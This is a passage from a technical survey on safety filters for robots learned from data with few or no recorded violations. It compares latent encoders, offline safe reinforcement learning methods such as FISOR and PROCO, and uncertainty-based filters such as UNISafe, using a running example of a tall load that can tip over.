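They prove that, for a filter that treats everything in a cell alike, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse while catching every hazard in the data. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with any safe transitions in it, and it reaches the minimum by refusing only those cells. For example, suppose one cell holds 60 safe transitions, a second holds 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe transitions and nine hazards. The filter must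 refuse the second and third cells, which hold 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With very fine cells, every transition would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlaps are comparable only between encoders with the same number of cells.

### A maze with a movable block

The experiment used a simulated U-shaped maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block stood at a random position. The camera images showed the block, but its position could not be inferred from the ball's position and speed. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and about 30,000 of these actions (16.8%) were hazards.

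Mootz and colleagues built three designs, which used the safety labels to train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder that only the filter used. In all three designs, the planner used the frozen model, which was the JEPA with action reconstruction from Toso and colleagues. They set each design's threshold by conformal calibration to accept about 2% of hazards.

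They also built 600 pairs of matched scenes. The two scenes in a pair differ only in the position of the block, which makes the same planned action hazardous in the first scene and safe in the second. The ball's position and speed are the same in both. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the first scene and accepts it in the second.

| | Frozen world model | Jointly trained | Separate safety encoder |
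|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Matched scenes in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Matched scenes separated by the filter | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The frozen model had lost almost all information about the block. The latents of two matched scenes were typically about 80,000 times closer together than those of scenes from different pairs. Its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

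All three filters met the 2% target, so the overall rate did not reveal that the first filter accepted more than one in seven of the hazards caused by the block, the one kind that the latent could not represent. That filter met the target by being strict about walls. Most hazards evidently had nothing to do with the block, so the conformal guarantee still held on average.

A shortage of violations cannot explain the failure, because this log had tens of thousands of hazards and its images showed the block. The log of the tall load, by contrast, has no falls. More hazards would probably not have changed the frozen model, because its losses never used the labels. The model learned to predict the next latent and to reconstruct the actions, and the pushes do not move the block. This is a case of selective collapse, and it resembles the failure of inverse dynamics to keep the stationary dot.

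The result for the jointly trained model is harder to interpret. It was trained with the labels but still retained very little information about the block. The researchers trained it only once, with a weight of one on the label loss, and a larger weight might have worked better. The separate encoder also had a different architecture and a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, and it was trained to predict the braking time as well. The experiment shows that adding labels to a world model's training is not always enough, but leaves open whether a separate encoder is always necessary.

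The refusal rates depend on more than whether a filter has information about the block. A reference filter that received the exact positions of the ball and the block, which is all the relevant information, still refused 25.9% of safe actions. This was more than the filter on the separate encoder refused, presumably because raw positions were harder for the reference filter's small classifier to use. For the same reason, overlap alone does not determine how well a trained filter will work. The filter on the jointly trained model refused slightly more safe actions than the filter on the frozen model, even though the jointly trained model had a slightly lower overlap.

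The matched scenes are the clearest evidence because they differ only in the block. They also detect traces of the block that don't show up in the cells. The jointly trained model put 98% of the pairs into a single cell, but its classifier separated 10% of them.

With the planner running, the robot reached the goal in 72% of the episodes where it was reachable, both without a filter and with the filter on the separate encoder. With the filter on the frozen and jointly trained models, it reached the goal in only 39% and 32% of those episodes, mostly because the filter kept stopping it. Without a filter, 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%, and the filter on the frozen model reduced them to 1% and 3%. These runs are weak evidence about which filter avoids the block best, because a difference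 of two percentage points is only three of the 150 episodes. The lower success rates do show how much the lost information hinders the robot by making the filter refuse actions.

### What the tests need

Each of these tests requires examples of danger or knowledge of where the danger is. The table shows what happens when engineers try them on the tall-load log, where every transition is labelled "safe".

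| Test | What it needs | Result on the tall-load log |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | Safe and unsafe examples | Zero divided by zero |
| Predicted safety compared with real outcomes | Trajectories that end in violations | No missed violation can appear |
| Fibre defect | True states, including unsafe ones | Covers only tilts below 1 |
| Overlap | Labelled hazards | Zero for every encoder |
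| Matched scenes | Pairs in which one scene is a hazard | No pairs |

The overlap is the most misleading of these because its best possible score is zero. If the data contain no hazards, no cell contains one, so even an encoder that gives every observation the same latent gets that score. Engineers could label transitions with tilts above 0.9 as hazards, since the arm cannot save the load there. But they would need to know the true tilt and the arm's strength, and the log might contain only five such transitions.

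A fibre defect estimated from the log can show that an encoder loses safety information, but it cannot rule this out. If the true tilts had been measured, the 50 near-boundary transitions would show that the encoder that levels off at 0.3 gives the same latent to loads with tilts of 0.3 and 0.95. But the estimate would be zero for an encoder that preserves the tilt perfectly up to 1 and gives fallen loads the same latents as upright ones.

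Matched scenes are probably the easiest test to add. Engineers could photograph the robot with its load upright and then, in the same place, with the load propped up at a tilt of 1.1. If the two latents are nearly the same, the encoder has lost the information about whether the load has fallen. If they differ, the encoder can represent a fallen load, but the predictor may still be unable to foresee a fall.

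## What happens in offline safe reinforcement learning with few or no violations?

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, without trial and error on the real system. Each transition in the data has a reward for progress on the task and a cost, which is zero unless the state breaks the constraint. The policy should earn a high reward at a low cost. It should also stay close to the behaviour in the data, because learned values are unreliable for actions the data do not contain. Some methods limit the expected total cost of an episode. Others aim for no violations and learn a value that marks states from which a violation can no longer be avoided.

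Researchers in offline safe reinforcement learning have deliberately removed violations from datasets and measured the effect. Their policies receive vectors of measurements, such as speeds and distances, instead of images, so there is no image encoder that could lose the relevant variable. This isolates the effect of missing violations.

### A value trained on zeros

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, present a method called FOCAL. They give each state a number $h(s)$, which is −1 if the cost is zero and 25 if it is positive. Like an earlier method called FISOR, FOCAL learns its value from the discounted safety Bellman equation of the latent safety filter, with the signs reversed so that a positive value means danger:

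$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')$$

where $Q_h(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that followed in the data.

If every cost in the data is zero, $h$ is −1 everywhere. Then $Q_h = -1$ everywhere solves the equation, because $(1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma(-1) = -1$. This solution is unique on the logged states and actions, so all of them count as safe, however large the dataset, and a load at a tilt of 0.95 gets the same value as an upright one.

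A single recorded fall would change this. Suppose the log contained the consecutive tilts 0.95, 0.967, 0.989 and 1.019, with the arm correcting as hard as it could. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the fallen state has a value of 25, and the three states before it have values of 24.7, 24.5 and 24.2, from latest to earliest. A neural network trained on 100,000 other transitions might still fit one fall badly, but the data would at least contain the information.

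A constant value gives the policy no signal about what to avoid. FISOR maximises reward in states that it classes as recoverable and minimises violations in the rest, so on safe-only data it only maximises reward. CAPS proposes several actions and chooses the one with the highest reward among those with an acceptable predicted cost. If all predicted costs are zero, every action is acceptable. LSPC trains an action generator on logged actions, with more weight on those whose value indicates greater safety. With a constant value the weights are equal, so the generator imitates the whole log.

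### Benchmarks full of violations

Researchers usually test offline safe reinforcement learning methods on DSRL, a collection of datasets that *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced. It has 38 tasks, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covering robot control, navigation and driving in simulation. The data contain both safe and unsafe trajectories, and violations can be very common. Keswani and colleagues wanted to train on zero-cost trajectories, but these made up less than 3% of the data in the three tasks they had chosen.

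Earlier work acknowledged needing such data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) combined a million random transitions with a million from an agent in training, because its framework requires wide coverage of unsafe trajectories. *SAFER* (2022), a method tested on robotic grasping, lists as a limitation that it may not learn constraints that generalise without unsafe examples.

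The benchmark's definition of safety is also lenient. In tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, one of the simulators, Keswani and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is at most 10. They divide costs by this limit, so a safe policy has a normalized cost of at most 1. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents LSPC, follows the benchmark in testing each method at three cost limits. Changing the limit makes the requirement more or less strict but doesn't change the violations in the training data.

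Good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that a method will work on safe-only logs. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained FISOR and LSPC on versions of the datasets without violations. Keswani and colleagues tested nine of the same tasks with the full data. On these nine, FISOR's average normalized cost is 0.39 with the full data and 12.5 without violations, and LSPC's rises from 1.29 to 8.9. The two groups used slightly different training settings, but that can hardly explain FISOR's thirtyfold increase.

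### Generating the missing violations

Xue and colleagues propose a remedy called PROCO, which adds imagined violations to the data. It first trains seven neural networks on the safe data to predict the next state, and keeps the five most accurate on held-out transitions. These five models form an ensemble.

The ensemble can predict where the robot will be, but the data do not show which places are dangerous. PROCO gets this information from a written description of the constraint. A large language model receives the description and an explanation of each number in the observation, then writes a short Python function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. The prompt specifies that the function should also flag states close to a violation.

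PROCO then checks that the function flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If the function fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first function flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second flagged 40%, because it counted anything within 0.60 metres of a hazard or 0.75 metres of a pillar as unsafe. The third reduced these distances to 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

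Next, PROCO starts from logged states, adds random noise to the policy's actions and predicts one step ahead. It keeps only the predictions that end in a violation according to the written function. If any of the five networks predicts an unsafe next state, the transition counts as unsafe. For imagined transitions, the value takes the worst of the five predictions $s'_1, \dots, s'_5$:

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ \max_i V_h(s'_i)\}$$

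The written function also relabels logged states close to danger as violations. The reward value and the policy are learned only from logged transitions.

A technician stopped one run with the tall load at a tilt of 0.95. With a full correction, the ensemble should predict a tilt of 0.967 one step later. A function that flags only tilts of 1 or more would classify this prediction as safe, so a one-step prediction would not reveal that the load was lost. A threshold of 0.96 would flag the prediction, and a threshold of 0.9 would also flag the logged frame.

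### The theorem and its assumption

Xue and colleagues prove that this approach finds every unrecoverable state under two assumptions. First, an unrecoverable state always leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the robot does. Second, for every state and action, the ensemble's predictions include the true next state. If $\gamma$ is also close enough to 1, $Q_h$ is positive for every action in every unrecoverable state.

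The proof follows all the predictions at once. Each of the five networks predicts a next state, then each predicts a successor to every one of those states, and so on. After three steps there are 125 imagined trajectories, and by the second assumption one of them is the real trajectory. If the real trajectory ends in a violation, taking the maximum over the predictions propagates that violation back to the starting state.

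The second assumption has to hold for states and actions missing from the data, which matter most here. All five networks learn from the same log, so they can share an error. For example, if the log contains no case of the load sliding off its base, all five may fail to predict it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the learned dynamics are rarely accurate enough for the assumption to hold.

They therefore prove a second, weaker bound that allows for model error. In this bound, the guaranteed value of an unrecoverable state falls by

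$$\gamma^{t}\, t\, K\, \delta$$

where $t$ is the number of steps to the violation, $\delta$ is the prediction error per step and $K$ measures how strongly the expected violation depends on the predicted states. Flagging states before they reach the true limit makes $t$ smaller. At a tilt of 0.95 the load needs three steps to fall, but only one to pass 0.96.

Another theorem, which makes no assumption about model error, states that adding PROCO never makes a logged state look meaningfully safer, because the state's learned value either does not fall or stays positive. The theorem does not cover the trained policy, which can still get worse. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot must obey a speed limit, adding PROCO raised LSPC's normalized cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

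### Results on safe-only data

The experiments cover 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In 12, a small robot navigates among obstacles, and in the other five, a robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the training sets and kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the written functions. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, with reward scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest. Behaviour cloning imitates the data.

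| Method | Reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Imitating safe data did not produce a safe policy in any task. The data still contained unrecoverable states, and a policy that imitates the data can reach them with nobody there to stop the run. FISOR, LSPC and CAPS did worse than plain imitation on average, which fits the argument that they optimize reward without a working estimate of danger.

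PROCO sharply reduced cost, but it also removed most of the reward. With PROCO, FISOR earned a reward of at most 0.03 in six of the 17 tasks, about as low as the worst trajectory in the data. The low cost may partly reflect inactivity, since a robot that hardly moves rarely hits anything. Some of these tasks are hard to do safely even with violations in the data. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, FISOR also earned almost nothing in the two tasks where a car has to press buttons. On the nine tasks that both studies tested, FISOR averaged a reward of 0.33 with the full data and 0.15 with PROCO on safe-only data, at a similar cost. This suggests that including real violations in the data increases reward considerably, although the two groups may have scaled rewards differently.

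### How much the imagined violations contribute

Xue and colleagues also removed parts of PROCO one at a time, using the version with FISOR.

| Version | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, one-step predictions | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No imagined transitions | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No relabelling of the log | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No noise in the imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Function not asked to be more conservative | 0.17 | 1.51 |
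| Function not checked against data | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| All imagined data used for reward and policy too | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Two-step predictions | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Five-step predictions | 0.15 | 4.41 |

The written function accounts for most of the improvement. FISOR alone had a cost of 10.70. Relabelling the log with the function, without any dynamics model, reduced this to 1.27, and adding imagined transitions reduced it to 0.60. Adding them also increased the number of tasks within the limit from seven to 15. A team that can state its constraint in terms of measured variables could start by relabelling its log, which is much simpler than training an ensemble.

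Longer predictions raised the average cost where the dynamics were hard to learn. In the navigation tasks, predicting five steps ahead instead of one raised it from 0.79 to 6.18. In the speed-limit tasks, where the learned dynamics were more accurate, it stayed about the same, at 0.15 and 0.18. Latent safety filters may have the same problem, because they often depend on predictions many steps ahead. PROCO can predict just one step because the cautious function moves the violation closer and the logged transitions supply the steps before it.

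These tests were not strictly safe-only, because the 100 unsafe samples helped correct the function, although they never entered the training data in the main experiment. In Walker2d the speed limit was 2.3415, and a function that flagged speeds 5% below the limit still missed two of the 100 samples. The observation contains only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot can exceed the limit during the step. Without any checks, the average cost was 1.45, but that version also lacked the feedback from safe data, so the contribution of the unsafe samples alone is unclear.

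Deleting violations from a benchmark also leaves a different log from one a cautious robot would record. Xue and colleagues deliberately kept states of varied feasibility. The benchmark's original policies often broke the constraints, so the remaining data still contain many states from shortly before a violation. The tall-load log has very few such states. If 10% of its transitions had tilts of 0.32 or more, they alone would account for the whole variance of 0.01. A function that flags at least 10% of this log would therefore have to treat tilts of about 0.32, or even smaller, as unsafe. Engineers could change the 10% requirement, but they would then have to choose the margin without guidance from the data.

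### When the data contain a few violations

When Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the benchmark's unsafe data, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 6.9, while FISOR with PROCO stayed near 0.75. The effect on FISOR varied widely between tasks. In HalfCheetah, one of the speed-limit tasks, its cost fell from 16.13 to almost zero. In the first car-and-buttons task, it fell only from 28.01 to between 15 and 21, depending on which violations the researchers selected.

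A few examples may be enough to locate a speed limit, because it depends on one measured number, whereas a collision depends on the positions of several objects relative to the robot and can happen in many more ways.

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL with reduced coverage on three speed-limit tasks. They kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest total cost and retrained the method.

| Task | Average cost per kept trajectory | Reward, all data | Reward, kept data | Normalized cost, kept data |
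|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The trained policies were safer than the trajectories they learned from. The kept trajectories still broke the speed limit often, so this does not contradict the results on safe-only data. For AntVelocity, 449 trajectories with an average cost of 10.46 add up to a total cost of about 4,700. Keswani and colleagues note that the test examines reduced, not absent, coverage of the boundary. It is good evidence that a method can work with far fewer violations than the benchmark supplies, at least for a speed limit, but it does not show whether a method can work with a log that contains none.

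The learned value is not reliable even when the data contain many violations. Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL on the full data for three other tasks and looked at the steps that preceded a violation in the same episode. The value had classified the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of these steps. Some of the errors may come from the policy's later actions, because a worse action can follow a safe one.

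Recorded violations can be useful even without cost labels. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use a small set of trajectories known to be bad, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and a large set of unknown quality. An encoder turns each state and action into a latent, and a linear model reads a cost between 0 and 1 from it. With $C(\tau)$ as the total discounted cost of a trajectory, training maximises

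$$\frac{\exp(C(\tau_{\text{bad}}))}{\exp(C(\tau_{\text{bad}})) + \exp(C(\tau_{\text{other}}))}$$

for pairs with one trajectory from each set, so the bad trajectories come to have higher costs. A second loss gives similar latents to steps from the same stretch of a trajectory. Burnwal and colleagues report policies nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative they tested. The method does need the bad trajectories, and with only the tall-load log there would be no pairs to compare.

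### From measurements to images

All the results above come from simulated tasks in which the policy receives numbers with known meanings. LSPC and FOCAL both use a latent (32 numbers in FOCAL), but it represents the action to take in a state that is already known. Neither method has to detect from images that a load is leaning, so their results do not show whether an image encoder would preserve information about the tilt.

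PROCO depends on known variables even more directly. For the tall load, the written function could be a single line that checks whether the size of the tilt is at least 0.8. A latent with hundreds of numbers has no entry called "tilt" for that line to check. Xue and colleagues write that PROCO does not yet work for vision-based tasks. They argue that models that process both images and text cannot yet write accurate enough cost functions for images, and that asking such a model to judge every sample would cost too much. With their settings, each round of predictions starts from 500,000 states, and the five networks produce 2.5 million predicted states to judge.

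Engineers could train a small network to estimate the tilt from the latent and use that estimate as the input to the written function. They would need measured tilts for the logged images, and the estimate would be reliable only for tilts like those in the log. Generating imagined violations would also be difficult, because the predictions start from latents of real images. With the encoder that levels off at 0.3, even the hardest push on a load at 0.95 leads to a predicted tilt of only 0.7. The function flags only tilts of 0.8 or more, so PROCO would generate no violation from this state and continue to treat the load as safe.

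The theorem does not guarantee safety here either. If the latent holds only x and y, five predictors can all forecast the next latent perfectly, which meets the theorem's condition that the true next latent be among their predictions. But the theorem also requires that the constraint be computable from the state, and it cannot be computed from x and y alone.

PROCO's check on real unsafe samples would reveal the failures of both encoders. With the encoder that levels off, the function would flag none of 100 images of fallen loads, because every estimated tilt would be 0.3. Feedback could lead the language model to lower the limit to 0.3, and the function would then catch every fall but also raise some false alarms. With the latent that holds only x and y, no function could flag the fallen loads without also flagging upright loads in the same places. The check needs only images of unsafe states,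 not recordings of how the robot got there, but the tall-load log contains no such images.

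## Can model uncertainty stand in for missing violations?

PROCO's written rule is hard to apply to a latent, but another approach needs no such rule. It measures how unfamiliar a transition is to the model, usually by epistemic uncertainty, and treats very unfamiliar transitions as failures. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the system. The tall-load log contains no falls and few near-falls, so a model trained on it should be uncertain about both. A filter that avoids uncertain predictions might then keep the load from falling, even with no recorded falls to learn from.

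### Staying close to safe demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, built such a filter from safe demonstrations alone, using latents learned from camera images. They trained a barrier function to be positive for latents like those in the demonstrations and negative for all others.

To create negative examples, the researchers first train a behaviour-cloning model on which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. They then draw random actions, keep those to which the model assigns low probability, and predict the latent state one step ahead. These predicted latents serve as "unsafe" examples, although nobody has checked whether they are dangerous. At runtime, the filter picks the action closest to the planner's that keeps the barrier function from crossing zero.

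In a simulated room with an obstacle, the filter cut the share of time the robot spent in collision or out of bounds from 46.72% to 0.28%. In a corridor with four corners, where the planner only drove straight ahead, it cut the share of time in collision from 81.00% to 1.56%. The researchers also tried a filter that rejected actions on which an ensemble's predictions varied too much. It hardly helped, leaving the shares above 42% in the room and 78% in the corridor. The ensemble filter looked only one step ahead, and when it found no acceptable action, it let the planner's action through.

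The barrier has no guarantee, because training enforces its conditions only at the sampled points. It also assumes that the demonstrations contain no unrecoverable states. The tall-load log violates that assumption, since a technician stopped one run at a tilt of 0.95. Training would give that state a positive score, as it would a state with the load upright.

### How UNISafe enlarges the failure set

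In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy present UNISafe, which adds a measure of model uncertainty to the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues. Unlike the barrier method, UNISafe can also learn from recorded failures.

The motivating example is a simulated car that must avoid a circular region and a rectangular one. The training data contain no drives into the rectangle. When the car enters the rectangle in the world model's predictions, it jumps to a safe place outside. A value function trained on these predicted drives would classify the rectangle as safe.

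The latent after the jump looks familiar because it represents a car in a safe place. The unfamiliar part is the transition, meaning the latent before the jump combined with the action, so UNISafe measures the uncertainty of transitions instead of latents.

It does so with $K$ small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot-arm tasks. Each takes a latent and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next latent. All are trained on the same log, encoded by the same frozen world model, but start from different random weights. The networks should converge on similar predictions where the log has plenty of data, but nothing in the training makes them agree where it has none.

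The disagreement measure is the Jensen–Rényi divergence. If $f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts, the uncertainty is

$$u_{t+1} = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\log \int f(z)^2\,dz$$

The first term measures the spread of all the predictions pooled. The second subtracts the average spread within each prediction, which represents noise that more data would not remove. Suppose two networks predict the next tilt, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If one predicts 0.8 and the other 1.0, $u$ is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two equally wide distributions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same two predictions give only 0.12, because the gap is within the expected noise. If both networks predict 0.8, $u$ is zero, even if the load is about to fall.

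Uncertainty counts as too high when it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each of 500 car trajectories, they find the 95th percentile of uncertainty across its steps. They then set $\epsilon$ to the 476th smallest of these 500 values. A new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps are at or below $\epsilon$. Using each trajectory's highest uncertainty instead would have raised $\epsilon$ enough to miss many unfamiliar transitions.

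Finally, the margin of the failure classifier $\ell$ changes to

$$\tilde\ell(z_t, u_t) = \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u_t)\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$. The safety Bellman equation then works as before, so a state also has a negative value if the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition later.

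Suppose the tall-load model's uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$ for every transition that starts from a tilt above 0.95. A load at 0.92 passes 0.95 four steps later even with full correction, so its value is negative even though the log contains no falls. This early warning depends on the predictor being accurate for those four steps.

If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. Halting makes sense for an arm holding a block in the air, but it would not save a load at 0.95.

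### A car with few recorded failures

Seo and colleagues knew the simulated car's equations of motion, so they could compute the correct answer for every state. In the first experiment, they trained on 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure region. UNISafe's value function reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

They compared UNISafe with a density estimate on latents alone, which treats a latent as unfamiliar if the log has few latents near it. The density estimate had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and classed 44% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe classed 5% of them as safe. One would expect this kind of error if imagined cars jump to familiar places. In test drives from random starting states, the car stayed safe 97% of the time with UNISafe and 64% of the time with the density estimate.

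The second experiment varied the number of recorded failures for a car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data always included 1,000 expert trajectories that never reached a failure or an unrecoverable state. The researchers added random trajectories, some of which hit the obstacle. The last two columns give balanced accuracy.

| Random trajectories added | Share of data in failure | Known failures only | With uncertainty |
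|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without recorded failures, the ordinary filter scores 0.50, the same as calling every state safe. Using model uncertainty recovers much of the missing information. Adding ten random trajectories raises the score by another 0.09, and with 500 trajectories, uncertainty no longer improves the score. The dip to 0.75 suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

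A more accurate value function did not always make the car safer. With 50 random trajectories, the researchers tested both filters from 181 difficult starting states, with the car heading towards the obstacle. The car stayed safe in 82% of these with uncertainty and 63% without. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starting states, the rates were 97% with uncertainty and 98% without, so uncertainty brought no overall gain.

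### Blocks and a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The main training set had 3,000 trajectories, including failures. For comparison, they trained one filter on 1,500 trajectories, all successful, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions.

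| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with another uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successes did about as well as the one with labelled failures, using half as many trajectories. This is encouraging for logs without violations, but the result did not hold when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. In that harder version, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 46% with the success-only filter, 49% with a filter that used only known failures, and 22% with one that used both known failures and uncertainty. Known failures and uncertainty appear to complement each other in this task.

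The last row of the table uses the variance between the networks' average predictions, without subtracting the expected noise. It has the lowest failure rate, but more than a quarter of the runs never finished.

They also subtracted the uncertainty from a policy's reward instead of building it into a filter. This policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26%, though a third of runs then did not finish.

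The hardware test used a robot arm and a Jenga tower. The training data had 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random motions without contact. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, now with a filter running. The tower still fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that used only known failures. The difference is too large to be chance. However, every replayed sequence needed correcting, so these figures do not show how often UNISafe would interrupt a careful player. In a demonstration with a human operator, it allowed the careful tilting that the task requires.

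### What the threshold guarantees

As with the bimanual failure detector, UNISafe's guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3 in the first car experiment, the guarantee still held, because a higher threshold can only reduce false alarms. But the share of unsafe states that the filter classed as safe rose from 5% to 56%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 instead cut the share of missed unsafe states to 3% but raised the share of safe states that the filter rejected from 7% to 15%. They could tell that the calibrated threshold was a good compromise only because they knew which states were unsafe, so engineers with a log of only safe states could not make the same check.

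Low uncertainty can also be misleading, because states that are common in the data are not always safe. If many runs had ended with a technician catching the load at 0.95, transitions near 0.95 would be common in both the training and calibration data. The networks would all predict that the load returns to upright, so their uncertainty would be low. More data of this kind would further reduce the filter's uncertainty about a state from which the robot cannot recover.

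Many unfamiliar states, however, are harmless. In the car task with the central obstacle, the car could safely leave the area covered by the data, but the uncertainty there was high. Seo and colleagues therefore tracked the car's true position and switched off the penalty outside that area. A robot with only a camera would not know its true position. The Jenga filter also halts when the tower looks very different, and the researchers say the robot would need more varied demonstrations to handle such a tower. A robot that carries the tall load into a newly painted room might also stop, even with the load upright.

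### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal construct a case in which all the networks make the same error. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone that increased the car's speed by half. The training data contained the same positions and steering commands at normal speed, so the networks agreed on where the car would go next. The uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

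This failure occurs only when the world has changed since the data were recorded. Any measure that depends only on the current latent and the action will fail in this way if neither reflects the change. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in an unchanged world.

They studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses, on four simulated tasks such as running and hopping. They trained each model five times and added an ensemble of five networks. Starting from familiar and unfamiliar states, the model predicted 50 steps, and the simulator then executed the same actions for comparison. From unfamiliar states, the uncertainty started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the body's position kept growing. The predicted trajectories seemed to drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks'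 predictions agree again. A comparable model that predicts body measurements directly became visibly unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high.

Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on the assumption they tested. UNISafe is partly protected because the Bellman equation keeps the lowest margin along a trajectory, so if a single transition exceeds the threshold, later agreement does not cancel the alarm. The drift is more dangerous when a prediction goes wrong gradually, with each step below the threshold. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, so it is unclear how often this would cause an accident. They did find that the imagined trajectories overestimated reward, and a similar bias in safety would make a filter too permissive.

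*Biased Dreams* attributes the drift to the way these models learn their latents, and suggests that a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term but also trains the filter against plausible shifts in the predicted latent. This gives some protection against errors that the networks agree on.

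### Learning from observed errors

Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal. After each step, they compare the predicted latent $\hat z_t$ with the latent $z_t$ that the encoder gives for the actual observation, and record the error $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$. The filter then assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by a similar amount. Instead of the value of the predicted latent, it uses the lowest value within a radius around it:

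$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{z}\ V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \leq \min(q_{t+1},\ q_{\max})$$

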